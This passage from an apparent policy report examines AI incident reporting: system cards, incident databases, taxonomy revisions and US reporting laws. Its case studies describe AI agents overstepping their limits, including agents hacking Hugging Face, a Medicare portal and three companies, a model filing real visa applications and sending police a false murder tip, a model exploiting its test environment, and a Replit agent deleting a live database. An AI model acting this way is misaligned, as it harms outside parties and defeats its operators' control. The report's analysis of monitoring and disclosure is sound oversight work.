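The overlap matters because a model can score well on questions it has effectively seen before.

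The index also scores companies on whether they disclose major security incidents and misuse involving their models. These are two of seven questions about monitoring after release, on which companies averaged 43%. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI got no points for any of the seven. A company could also earn points for running a bug bounty or having a way for users to send feedback, so the 43% does not measure incident reporting alone.

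A company's score can depend heavily on the scoring system. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) uses AI models to score documents for completeness and gives the most weight to safety. It put xAI among the highest-scoring developers, at about 80%, but xAI had scored only 14 out of 100 in the Transparency Index. The two projects assessed different versions of xAI's model, Grok, but they also used different questions. The Transparency Index includes 34 questions about how a company built its model, and xAI scored at most three points on them.

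A complete card can still describe weak tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes its own format for reporting tests, warns that developers could present a high completeness score as evidence of rigorous testing. Outside testing is also hard to judge from a card. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), system cards often mention third-party evaluators only in general terms and give little detail about their methods.

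### Agents without their own cards

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* covers 30 widely used agents that were available to the public at the end of 2025. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents and correspondence with developers. They marked "none found" when they had no evidence and "none" when they had confirmed that something was absent, a distinction that most incident databases do not make.

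Eight of the fields were about safety, testing and social impact. Across the 30 agents, 135 of these 240 fields had no public information.

| Type of agent | Agents | Safety fields with no information |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |

Only four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make both these agents and the models they run on. Most of the other agents run on models from those three companies, so a customer could read a card of several hundred pages about the model and find nothing about the agent.

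HubSpot's Breeze, which lets businesses build agents from templates, shows why a finished agent is hard to document. OpenAI supplies the model, HubSpot supplies the templates and safeguards, and the customer decides what the agent may do without approval. HubSpot cannot foresee every use and the customer cannot inspect the model, so a useful card for the finished agent would need information from all three.

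The index may miss safety work that developers never published, and its researchers did not test any agents. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries but gave substantive comments on only four agents. The index also excludes products that companies use only internally, so it would have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### What happens to a card after release

Developers do revise their cards, at least in the first few days after publication. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The next day, it removed a quotation that had come from a different Claude model and corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group.

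Anthropic made a more important revision to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 two days after publishing it in June. The company had changed one of its safeguards, so it rewrote the description and deleted a footnote that no longer applied. The April and June revisions corrected mistakes or reflected a product change, but did not add failures discovered in use.

Cards can still include such failures. Wan and colleagues mention OpenAI's addendum to its GPT-5 system card, which covers sensitive conversations, as an example of post-release disclosure about mental health effects. An addendum has the advantage of staying attached to the model people are using.

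OpenAI's public response to the Hugging Face break-in mostly concerned its next model, GPT-6 Astra. Before releasing Astra, the company announced that it had trained the model to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably and added monitoring that could stop unauthorised activity, and promised more detail in the system card. It also reported that, in retrospective tests, the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. That is useful information about GPT-5.6 Sol, but a Sol customer might not think to look for it in an announcement about a different model.

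### Links between cards and incidents

Anthropic's September card partly connects a model to past incidents. Its summary attributes the higher risk rating to "recent incident disclosures" and refers readers to the August risk report. It does not name the incidents or give their entry numbers in a public database, so readers have to identify them themselves.

The card also reports that while an outside partner was testing Mythos 5.1, the model exploited a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated this low severity. The AI Incident Database would probably not count it as an incident, because there is no sign of harm or near harm. The card may therefore be the main public record of a failure that other developers could learn from when securing their own tests.

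Linking incident reports to cards is no easier than linking cards to incident reports. The AI Incident Database has a field for the systems involved but none for their cards. One of the models in the Hugging Face record is unidentified, so an editor can't look up its card. Attaching cards to incident reports, as CSET has proposed, would help.

A link would need to include the card's version as well as its name. The description of safeguards in Anthropic's Fable 5 card on 10 June was out of date a day later. An investigator who read the revised card could wrongly conclude that the new safeguards were in place during an earlier incident.

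With reliable links, a researcher could check whether the developer had tested for the failure that later occurred. If it had, the test may have been too easy or unlike real use. If it hadn't, other developers might want to add such a test. Rao and colleagues could only compare broad categories, so they could not check this for any particular model.

### Why developers leave things out

Security is the strongest reason for leaving some details out. A full account of how a model escaped from a test could help an attacker, or show another company's agents how to do the same. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the speed of Anthropic's research, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. The public cannot judge whether the redaction was justified. But METR saw the evidence and published its own conclusion, so the public could learn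 the result without the details.

Companies could often disclose more without much risk. Eight of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index disclose how they protect their models from theft. Anthropic and Google are among them, although both have cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

Companies also commonly withhold information to protect trade secrets, especially about training data and computing power. IBM got all 34 points for the questions on how it built its model, and disclosed an estimated cost of $10 million. That shows a company can disclose these details, but IBM's model was small. Wan and colleagues found that companies were most secretive about the models thought to have used the most computing power, and those companies have more to lose if a rival copies them.

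Disclosure can also lead to lawsuits. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright cases discourage companies from describing their training data, and that customers could use published risk tests to sue the companies. The legal concern is sensible, but evidence of serious risks is one of the main reasons for customers to read a card.

The cards are also already very long. Anthropic's June card had 319 pages, and Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents regularly, concentrates on what is new in each one. A list of every complaint and minor error would make them even harder to use. But poor organisation is part of the problem. *AI Transparency Atlas* examined five frontier models' documents and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, and counted 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information. A short list of serious incidents would not make a 319-page document much harder to use if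 readers knew where to find the list.

None of these reasons is very persuasive when an incident is already public. A date and a link to the AI Incident Database would reveal no trade secrets and give attackers nothing new. A company might still worry that listing an incident would look like an admission of fault, but it could include a disclaimer in the system card like the one on the EU's draft form for high-risk systems.

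## How reporting schemas have been revised

Since 2020, databases, taxonomies and laws about AI incidents have changed, often because people found cases that did not fit. Most changes allowed for more cases or more detail, though New York narrowed its reporting rule before it took effect.

### Rejected reports at the AI Incident Database

The AIID opened to the public in November 2020. Two years later it had more than 300 incidents, and its review queue had filled with reports that editors found useful but could not accept.

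At least nine of these reports described Israeli security forces using facial recognition on Palestinians at checkpoints. McGregor and colleagues explain that the editors were waiting for a known case of the system misidentifying someone, because without one they had no specific harm to record. They could have treated the system's existence as the harm, since it arguably affected Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination. But an incident also had to be something that would not have happened without AI, and Palestinians might argue that the checkpoint's human operators would still harm them without the cameras.

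Other rejected reports were less contentious. In a December 2022 announcement, McGregor and colleagues cite a news story about an AI "prosecutor" in China that had not yet led to any known harm. Another story was about the risk of deepfakes in online relationships but described no specific case. A third covered research in which small changes to a stop sign made image-recognition software misidentify it, a weakness nobody had yet exploited.

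The editors created the "issue" label for reports like these. They took the idea from computer security, where a flaw in a company's server software and the exposure of its data are different kinds of record. An issue can become an incident. If someone documented a misidentification at a checkpoint, editors could open a new incident and attach the reports they had already collected.

McGregor and colleagues also hoped that a second tier would encourage disclosure. If a law punished companies for failing to report incidents, a company could report a doubtful case early in return for a waiver of penalties and leave its classification until later.

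### Variants and a new numbering system

The checkpoints raised a second problem. If journalists documented 500 misidentifications, 500 separate records would overwhelm the editors, but a single record would hide how often the system failed. The editors proposed "variants", which are incidents that share a known incident's causes and AI systems and produce similar harms. They expected chatbots and image generators to produce thousands of variants, and thought developers could use large collections of them as safety tests.

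The definition is hard to apply because editors can rarely tell from news reports whether similar failures share a cause, as with the two braking Teslas. An editor who files one case as a variant of another has to guess, and the guess may discourage people from investigating the variant separately.

Variants also affect the annual totals. Suppose a chatbot fault harmed 50 people in 2021 and another 50 in 2023. If editors gave each of the 2021 cases its own incident number but recorded the 2023 cases as variants of the first incident, the number of new incidents would fall from 50 to zero, although the chatbot was no safer.

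McGregor and colleagues designed a longer identifier so that people could cite a particular variant. It gives the organisation that assigned the number, the incident and the variant, so the third variant of incident 101 would be AIID:101.3. A Dutch government database could use NL:101 for a different incident without causing confusion. Existing records would not need new numbers, because a plain "101" would still refer to the original incident.

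The three changes have been adopted to different degrees. Issue reports were already searchable by December 2022, with machine translations into Spanish and French. Variants were only planned then, but the database now accepts them. It is unclear how many of either the editors have collected. The longer identifier has had less effect, and even recent records, such as Incident 1604 on the Hugging Face break-in, still use a plain number. It was mainly meant to connect many databases, but McGregor wrote in June 2026 that this network "has not materialized in the way we hoped".

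The AIID's current guide still uses the word "issue" for a category similar to what the OECD calls a "hazard". The OECD's hazards include near misses, which the AIID classes as incidents. Renaming one category to match the other would therefore not make them equivalent unless someone first found the near misses among the AIID's incidents and moved them.

### The OECD's path from definitions to fields

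The AIID's editors were already advising an OECD working group on a similar two-tier system in 2022. The OECD reviewed existing definitions in 2023, published its own in 2024 and released its common reporting framework in 2025. This order was sensible because governments need to know which events they are describing before they can usefully agree on reporting fields.

McGregor says that the AIID helped lay the foundations for the framework, and that it prompted work on incident standards at ETSI and ISO, a European and an international standards body. Others have borrowed the definitions. The Federation of American Scientists proposed using them, at least at first, in a US reporting system, because no alternative was universally accepted. It expected that a broad collection of cases would then help standards bodies develop better categories.

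The OECD's monitor now includes hazards, which make up about 37% of its records. An analyst who compared the full total with an older count of incidents alone would see a 58% increase that came entirely from the wider scope. The monitor labels hazards and incidents separately, so an analyst who notices the labels can easily avoid this mistake.

The OECD uses language models to sort its news articles, so it could apply a new definition to old cases more easily than the AIID could. It could run the articles through the models again, while the AIID's volunteers would have to reread thousands of reports.

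### New versions of the CSET and MIT taxonomies

CSET's first set of labels for the AIID included an overall severity rating. The second set defines harm in more detail but drops that rating. The AIID keeps the two sets under separate names, CSETv0 and CSETv1, so researchers can still see the original judgements.

Because of this change, nobody can use CSET's labels to tell whether incidents have become more severe. The MIT tracker's severity scores are not a substitute, because a language model assigns them on a different scale.

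CSET gave "near miss" one meaning in 2023 and another in 2025, without version numbers, so a reader who finds the term in a spreadsheet may not know which meaning applies.

The MIT repository's list of risks has grown from 23 subdomains to 24 with the addition of multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI systems interact. The AI Incident Database's MIT page still describes 23 subdomains and calls the description provisional. Software labelled the 988 incidents using the shorter list, so none could be labelled as multi-agent. A search for that label would find nothing, even if some of the incidents involved multi-agent failures.

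The AIID could update its page in an afternoon, but it would also need to rerun the classifier on old incidents. If it labelled only new ones, multi-agent failures would seem to begin in the year of the update.

### How New York narrowed its rule

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined a "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Developers would also have had to report some events below that threshold if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. These included a model autonomously doing something no user had requested, and a critical failure of technical controls.

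New York then rewrote the RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's law. The new version lowered the casualty threshold to more than 50, but a loss of control now counts only if it causes death or injury, as in California. The earlier wording would have given New York a stronger case for requiring a report on the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack.

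The law does not apply until the start of 2027, so there are no old reports to relabel. The main benefit of the rewrite is that a company can use much the same definition in both states, but New York will probably not collect the evidence about lesser failures that its original bill would have required.

Matias and Zhang suggest extending reporting beyond developers to others in the supply chain. New York decides which developers to cover partly by how much computing power they use to train a model, but an agent's risk also depends on its autonomy, its tools and where people use it. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads itself from device to device. The developer of such a model may have no way to see what the worm does.

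### What OpenAI and GovAI want to change

The agent incidents of 2026 led to a series of proposals, but by early December the US had adopted only voluntary guidance.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. It wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI would limit these incidents to conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

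That wording closely fits the Hugging Face attack, and the word "could" means an unsuccessful attack might also count. It would cover few other kinds of failure. For example, an agent that escaped its test environment and spent a week copying itself around its developer's own network would not have involved a third party.

In September, GovAI published seven broader recommendations for the US states and the EU.

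| Recommendation | What it could add to the records |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Escapes and failed attacks that injure nobody |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Failures of models that customers have never used |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases | Findings that do not come from the developer |
| Make it easier to attribute an agent's actions | Whose agent was responsible |
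| Specify which data developers must preserve | Logs from before anyone knew there was a problem |
| Pilot legal protection for early, candid reports | Details a company might otherwise leave out |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | Whether the repair happened, and what other companies can learn from it |

The last recommendation would change EU practice as well. OpenAI told the EU about the Hugging Face break-in, but EU rules do not require developers to routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry. Another company could repeat the mistake even though a regulator already had a report explaining it.

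### Two bills in Congress

Two relevant bills were introduced before the Hugging Face break-in. On 18 June, three members of the House of Representatives introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), or H.R. 9333. According to the House Science Committee's summary, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would run a voluntary programme for reporting AI vulnerabilities, failures and other flaws, and would support common definitions and a national database.

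A bill with nearly the same name had reached a House committee in September 2024. Open States' page on the *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) shows that the committee approved it by voice vote, but lists no later action. The new title replaces "incident" with "flaw". A flaw can exist before it harms anyone, so the new word suits a system that also collects warnings.

McGregor thinks governments should start with security incidents, because they have collected security data for decades and companies see the benefit. He recommends clearly labelling the collection as AI security data and expanding it to other kinds of harm later. This is probably the easiest way to start, but the expansion would make the total jump, so governments would need to keep publishing the security figures separately.

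The second bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, would require certain developers to report incidents. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that companies would have seven days after discovering a dangerous incident to notify the Commerce Department, which would tell Congress about the most serious threats within 48 hours. Reportable events would include a model's attempts to evade human oversight. A rule based on behaviour would cover many cases that California's rule misses, because developers would have to report the behaviour even if it hadn't injured anyone.

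### The White House and "control incidents"

The White House process began after another failure. Anthropic disclosed in October that a model had been practising on a copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August, and that the department processed none of them.

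President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that it adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle advanced AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Emil Michael, a defence official, will build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

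According to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026), Michael was still describing "progress" on national reporting standards on 12 November. The task force also discussed how banks, energy firms and emergency services could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December.

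Federal agencies have been faster to introduce new terms. NIST's existing definition of a cybersecurity incident covers events in which a computer system or its information is the target, but in the visa case the AI system caused the problem and nobody had attacked it. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) therefore introduces the term "control incident" for an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. A control incident can happen during development, testing or use, and need not affect anyone outside the company. A "control near-miss" is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

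The table applies the new federal definition and OpenAI's proposed wording to four cases.

| Case | OpenAI's proposed addition to SB 53 | Federal "control incident" |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's model files real visa applications | Probably not, because it did not need to get past any security | Probably |
| A malicious email makes Microsoft 365 Copilot send out private data | Possibly, though OpenAI's main concern is models in training or evaluation | No, because the attacker's instructions caused the leak |
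| Replit's agent deletes a live database during a freeze | Probably not, because it already had access | Probably |

The federal definition better fits failures that have no attacker, but it depends on the limits each operator sets. If one company forbids its agents to contact outsiders and another has no such rule, the same unexpected email could be a control incident at the first and an ordinary event at the second. The definition includes implicit policies, which may help, but a careful company could still record more incidents than a less careful one.

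The word "significant" also leaves companies a lot of discretion. The agencies advise developers to create their own severity scores and list a common approach as future work. Until one exists, a severity score of 3 may mean different things at OpenAI and Google.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists as future work an update to the agency's older, general guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents.

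### Deadlines do not speed up detection

Several of the proposals are responses to slow reporting. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test.

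A short deadline would help in cases like the Australian one, where the company already knew. It would help much less with the false murder tip that Anthropic's model sent to Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer, the model sent the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September and the police heard about it in early October. A deadline that starts when the company discovers the incident would apply only to the last part of that delay. To shorten the rest, regulators would need to require better monitoring.

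### Keeping categories current and years comparable

Revising a reporting schema can make earlier and later data hard to compare. Suppose a database receives 100 incidents a year and labels 30 of them "lack of capability or robustness", including six in which several agents interacted badly. In 2027 it adds a category for multi-agent failures. The new category rises from zero to six and the old one falls from 30 to 24, which looks like a 20% improvement even though the AI systems have not changed.

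Leaving the list unchanged would keep the totals comparable but hide the six multi-agent cases indefinitely. The usual compromise is to revise the list and keep enough information to reconstruct the old series.

The easiest way to keep track of revisions is to record, with each label, the version of the taxonomy, the date and the person or model that assigned it. The AIID partly does this by keeping CSET's two sets of labels separate. The rules for which incidents to include also need version numbers, because changes to them are harder to notice. McGregor says that the AIID still "constantly refines" its criteria after eight years, so a chart of its incidents by year combines decisions that editors made under different rules.

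Relabelling goes further, because it puts old and new cases into the same categories, but it is slow by hand. At ten minutes each, the 9,218 incidents in the OECD's monitor would take more than 1,500 hours, while a random sample of 200 would take about 33. If 40 of the 200 belonged in a new category, researchers could estimate that about 20% of all the incidents did, with a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to show that a category is not new. The sample would not produce a reliable figure for each year, because 200 records spread over several years leave only a few dozen for each.

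Language models can relabel every record with little effort. But a new model may apply an unchanged definition differently from the old one, so an apparent trend could come from the change of classifier. To check, researchers could run both models on the same old records and measure how often their labels differ. They should also keep the earlier labels in case the new ones turn out to be worse.

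Free text makes later relabelling possible. An editor who wrote in 2024 that "two purchasing agents kept raising each other's bids" supplied what a future annotator would need, even if no suitable category existed yet. But free text helps only if somebody mentioned the important fact. If a short description doesn't mention a second agent, an annotator cannot tell whether there wasn't one or the reporter did not consider it relevant.

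Changes to an entry rule are the hardest to reverse, because nobody can relabel a case that was never recorded. When the AIID created its "issues" category, it already had examples because editors had kept the reports they could not accept. California has no such backlog, so if it starts requiring near-miss reports in 2028, it will have none from 2026 or 2027, and companies may have deleted the logs by then. GovAI's recommendation that developers preserve specified data would therefore be useful even before lawmakers agree on a wider definition.

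When the definition changes, the state could ask companies to say whether they would also have had to file each report under the old definition. If reports then rose from two a year to 30, and only three met the old definition, officials would know that most of the increase came from the change in definition.

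## Have gaps in the categories hidden new kinds of failure?

People usually add a category after a failure that did not fit the old ones. The missing category may sometimes have hidden the failure, but a failure can also go unrecognised because nobody noticed it, or because the company that noticed it kept quiet. A new category would do little about either problem.

### A test for hidden failures

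A gap in the categories has hidden a kind of failure if all of these are true:

- Cases had already happened.
- Somebody tried to record them, and the schema refused them or gave them a label that concealed what was new.
- People recognised the problem later than they would have with a suitable category.

Suppose a hospital's reporting system has one code for "dosage error" and receives 300 such reports a year. In 30 of them, a nurse had relied on a chatbot that confused two drugs with similar names. Five years later, a pharmacist rereads the reports and finds the pattern within a week. The gap in the categories hid this failure, because a code for chatbot advice would have let someone count the cases in the first year.

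Real histories are harder to judge because nobody can rerun them with a better form. But an analyst can divide the delay into three stages: before anyone noticed the failure, between noticing and reporting it, and between the report and a response. A missing label cannot explain why a company failed to notice something. An analyst can also check whether newspapers, courts or regulators recognised the problem while the databases still had no category for it.

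If nobody filed a case, its absence from a database does not show that a gap in the categories hid it. On 5 August 2024, share prices plunged in Japan and the US. Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok report in *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* that the IMF linked the fall to algorithmic trading, but that AI incident databases had no record of it. They attribute this to the databases' dependence on volunteers and news stories. The OECD's types of harm include economic harm, so a label for the losses already existed. If someone had submitted the case, editors would still have needed evidence that the trading programs were AI.

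The table gives the main dates for three kinds of failure. The dates for agents cover Anthropic's visa applications and false police tip, and OpenAI's breach of an Australian Medicare website.

| | Psychological harm linked to chatbots | Sexual images made with AI | Agents acting outside their instructions in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First event | By early 2023 | Late 2017 | May 2026 |
| First record | March 2023: a newspaper reports a suicide in Belgium | December 2017: a news story about face-swapped pornography | By 12 August 2026: OpenAI's internal record of the Medicare breach |
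| First category | Before June 2022: CSET's "psychological harm". August 2024: MIT's "overreliance and unsafe use" | February 2018: Reddit's ban on faked sexual images | October 2026: the US government's "control incident" |
| First official response | February 2023: Italy restricts the chatbot Replika | July 2019: Virginia makes malicious sharing a crime | September 2026: Australia investigates the Medicare breach |

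### Psychological harm linked to chatbots

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. The next month, the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man had killed himself after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot on an app called Chai. The AI Incident Database lists his death. The problem was therefore on record more than a year before MIT published a category that explicitly included emotional dependence.

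CSET's first set of labels for the database included "psychological harm", but the second set, which annotators used from June 2022 to June 2024, did not list it as a separate type. The timing was unfortunate, because ChatGPT came out during those two years and millions of people began talking to chatbots.

The change mattered little when somebody died, because annotators could record the death as a tangible harm. It mattered more when someone had suffered no tangible harm but had come to depend on a chatbot and was sleeping badly or avoiding friends. If the gap hid anything, it probably hid cases like this, which might have served as warnings before anyone died.

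Even so, a better label would not have revealed how common the problem was. Mengesha and colleagues found only two records of chatbots and self-harm for 2024, and a perfect category would have contained the same two. The public learned much more about the scale in October 2025, when OpenAI published the share of its users who showed signs of suicidal planning. Only OpenAI had the conversations needed to calculate that figure.

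There was also no obvious place to report a chatbot that made someone's mental health worse. Mengesha and colleagues note that hospitals and clinics were slow to adopt AI, so people turned to general-purpose chatbots instead. As of May 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had not approved any chatbot to diagnose, treat or cure a mental health disorder. A doctor who suspects that an approved drug has harmed a patient can report it to the agency, but has no equivalent system designed for reporting suspected harm from ChatGPT.

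Lawsuits did more than incident databases to bring the problem to American regulators' attention. The mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida sued Character.AI in October 2024, and other families later sued too. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots.

The missing category therefore did not hide suicides linked to chatbots. It may have delayed recognition of slower psychological harm, but there is too little evidence to say by how much. Most such cases would never have reached an annotator anyway, because newspapers rarely report harms like increased loneliness.

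### Sexual images made with AI

In late 2017, a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses swapped in. The news site Motherboard reported on them that December, and Reddit banned such material two months later. In 2019, the security firm Deeptrace counted nearly 15,000 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornographic.

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020. By then, journalists had named the problem, a company had measured it and at least one US state had outlawed a form of it, so the database's categories cannot have delayed any of these steps.

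The law did have a gap, however, because many laws against sharing intimate images without consent were written for real images. Virginia amended its law in July 2019 to include falsely created ones. Before that, a woman could show the police what somebody had done to her, and they might still have had no suitable offence to charge. The gap delayed help for victims even though everyone involved could recognise the harm.

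A suitable name did not guarantee quick action either. It took Congress until 2025, more than seven years after the Motherboard story, to pass a law requiring platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

The main problem today is that one category combines different kinds of harm. MIT's domain taxonomy puts "humiliating or sexual imagery" in the same subdomain as fraud, scams and plagiarism. If incidents in that subdomain rose from 100 to 150, a reader could not tell whether criminals had published more fake investment adverts or teenagers had made more fake nude pictures of their classmates. Banks could act on the adverts, but schools and social media platforms would have to deal with the pictures.

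The categories did not hide this kind of failure, but they do make it difficult to count.

### Agents in 2026

In 2026, companies disclosed several cases in which an agent did something its operator had not intended. The four below involved no attacker.

| Case | When it happened | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| An Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department | One in May, 19 in August | Public on 9 October |
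| An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a killing | 18 July | Police in early October, public on 9 October |
| An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | Australian officials in September, public about two weeks after OpenAI's first email |
| Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems during an outside laboratory's test | 2026 | Public after nearly two months |

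The Medicare case is the best documented. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament. The agent was researching medical spending when it broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, and SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese giving a similar assurance about personal information.

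The documents make it possible to divide the delay into stages.

| Stage | Length |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's first email to the Australian government | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the public announcement | About 14 days |

No category could have shortened the first stage, because OpenAI did not know about the breach until its security team found it in a review of billions of training and evaluation runs.

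The second stage was largely OpenAI's choice. Fischer and Presta report that the company has apologised for waiting to finish its investigation before sharing what it knew, but no reporting rule clearly required it to act sooner. If a rule had required OpenAI to tell the affected government within 15 days of recording the breach, Australia would have heard by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. With a 72-hour deadline, it would have heard by 15 August.

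A misleading label may have slowed the last stage. OpenAI labelled its email as being about a "security vulnerability" and sent it to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws, although the text did explain that an OpenAI model had accessed files. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. They then spent several days confirming that the flaw existed. The prime minister's office and the country's main cybersecurity officials did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email arrived.

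Staff would probably have moved faster if the email had been titled "Our AI agent broke into your website". But even if the label accounted for all nine days, they were less than a tenth of the time between the breach and the announcement. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Albanese criticised OpenAI's response. The government has since created a taskforce, and the case has strengthened its argument for an AI safety law in 2027.

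### The false tip and the visa applications

The Philadelphia police had a record of the false tip from the start, filed as spam, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Spam was a reasonable label for a worthless tip, but it did not show that an AI company's test had started contacting police forces.

No one could have chosen a more precise label without knowing that an AI had written the tip. The model had presented itself as a possible witness and claimed to have seen someone matching "the description", although the website gave no description. A careful detective might have noticed that mistake but would more likely have suspected a prankster than an AI.

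The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that US authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) dates the tip to 18 July. For most of those two months, Anthropic had not yet detected the tip.

Annotators could also disagree about whether the model broke its instructions. Anthropic had asked it to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. It was told not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but Anthropic had not mentioned forms in general. An annotator who looked only at the written rules might not call the tip a "control incident", though one who considered what Anthropic obviously wanted probably would.

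The visa applications show how late detection can let a failure repeat. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one application to May and the other 19 to August. If Anthropic had noticed the first one and fixed the test, it might have prevented the rest. A model that filed false insurance claims or made false emergency calls could do much more damage in three months.

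### Would a better category have revealed the agents sooner?

The databases' categories matter even less in Google's case. Fischer and Presta report that Google told the public about the Gemini intrusions only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The company could have described them in a blog post without waiting for a regulator to name them.

People also knew before 2026 that agents could ignore their instructions. The AI Incident Database already had a record of the Replit deletion. Since 2024, MIT's list of risks had included AI that pursues its own goals, although that label does not fit a model that files a visa form while trying to finish a test.

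The more important gap was in the law. No known escape from a test environment has clearly met the definitions in US state laws, so a company that discovers one has no clear deadline under those laws for reporting it. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) describes a similar delay after OpenAI's agents took over the German wiki. Reuters reported that company officials had known about the takeover for weeks before OpenAI confirmed it in September. OpenAI responded that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment.

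The lack of a legal category may therefore have added weeks of delay in the Medicare case. Slow detection seems to have caused more of the delay there and in the case of the police tip. For Gemini, the public evidence suggests that the delay came from Google's decision not to speak sooner. None of the four cases shows that a missing database category hid the behaviour itself.

### Failures that companies found late

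Anthropic's own searches show how easily a company can miss a serious incident. In July 2026, it scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. It found three cases of models gaining unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan had missed some transcripts of tests with internet access. The company found them in August while preparing material for METR, and they contained a fourth case, from January.

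Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million, and a Claude model reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

The missed case resembles one that a database excludes at entry. The July search covered only some of the relevant transcripts, so the January incident could not appear in the results. A new harm label would not have helped, because the company had never opened the right files.

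Automated monitoring can fail in the same way. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, studied incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. People such as engineers and customers reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. The automatic monitors also raised false alarms more often about generative AI (11.0% compared with 3.8%).

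The researchers give two explanations for the higher figure. Nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and many of the monitors were adapted from tools for older services. One monitor in the study raises an alarm when more than 4% of requests fail within an hour. If a chatbot gives a customer the wrong answer, that monitor still counts the request as successful. Users often had to report such answers.

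This supports part of the case for better categories, because a monitor can detect only what its designers chose to measure. But "incident" has a different meaning in this study. Among the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues examined closely, about half were performance problems, such as slow responses, and another third were failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved invalid outputs. The 38.3% therefore does not measure what share of harmful AI behaviour companies miss.

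### Why companies don't report what they find

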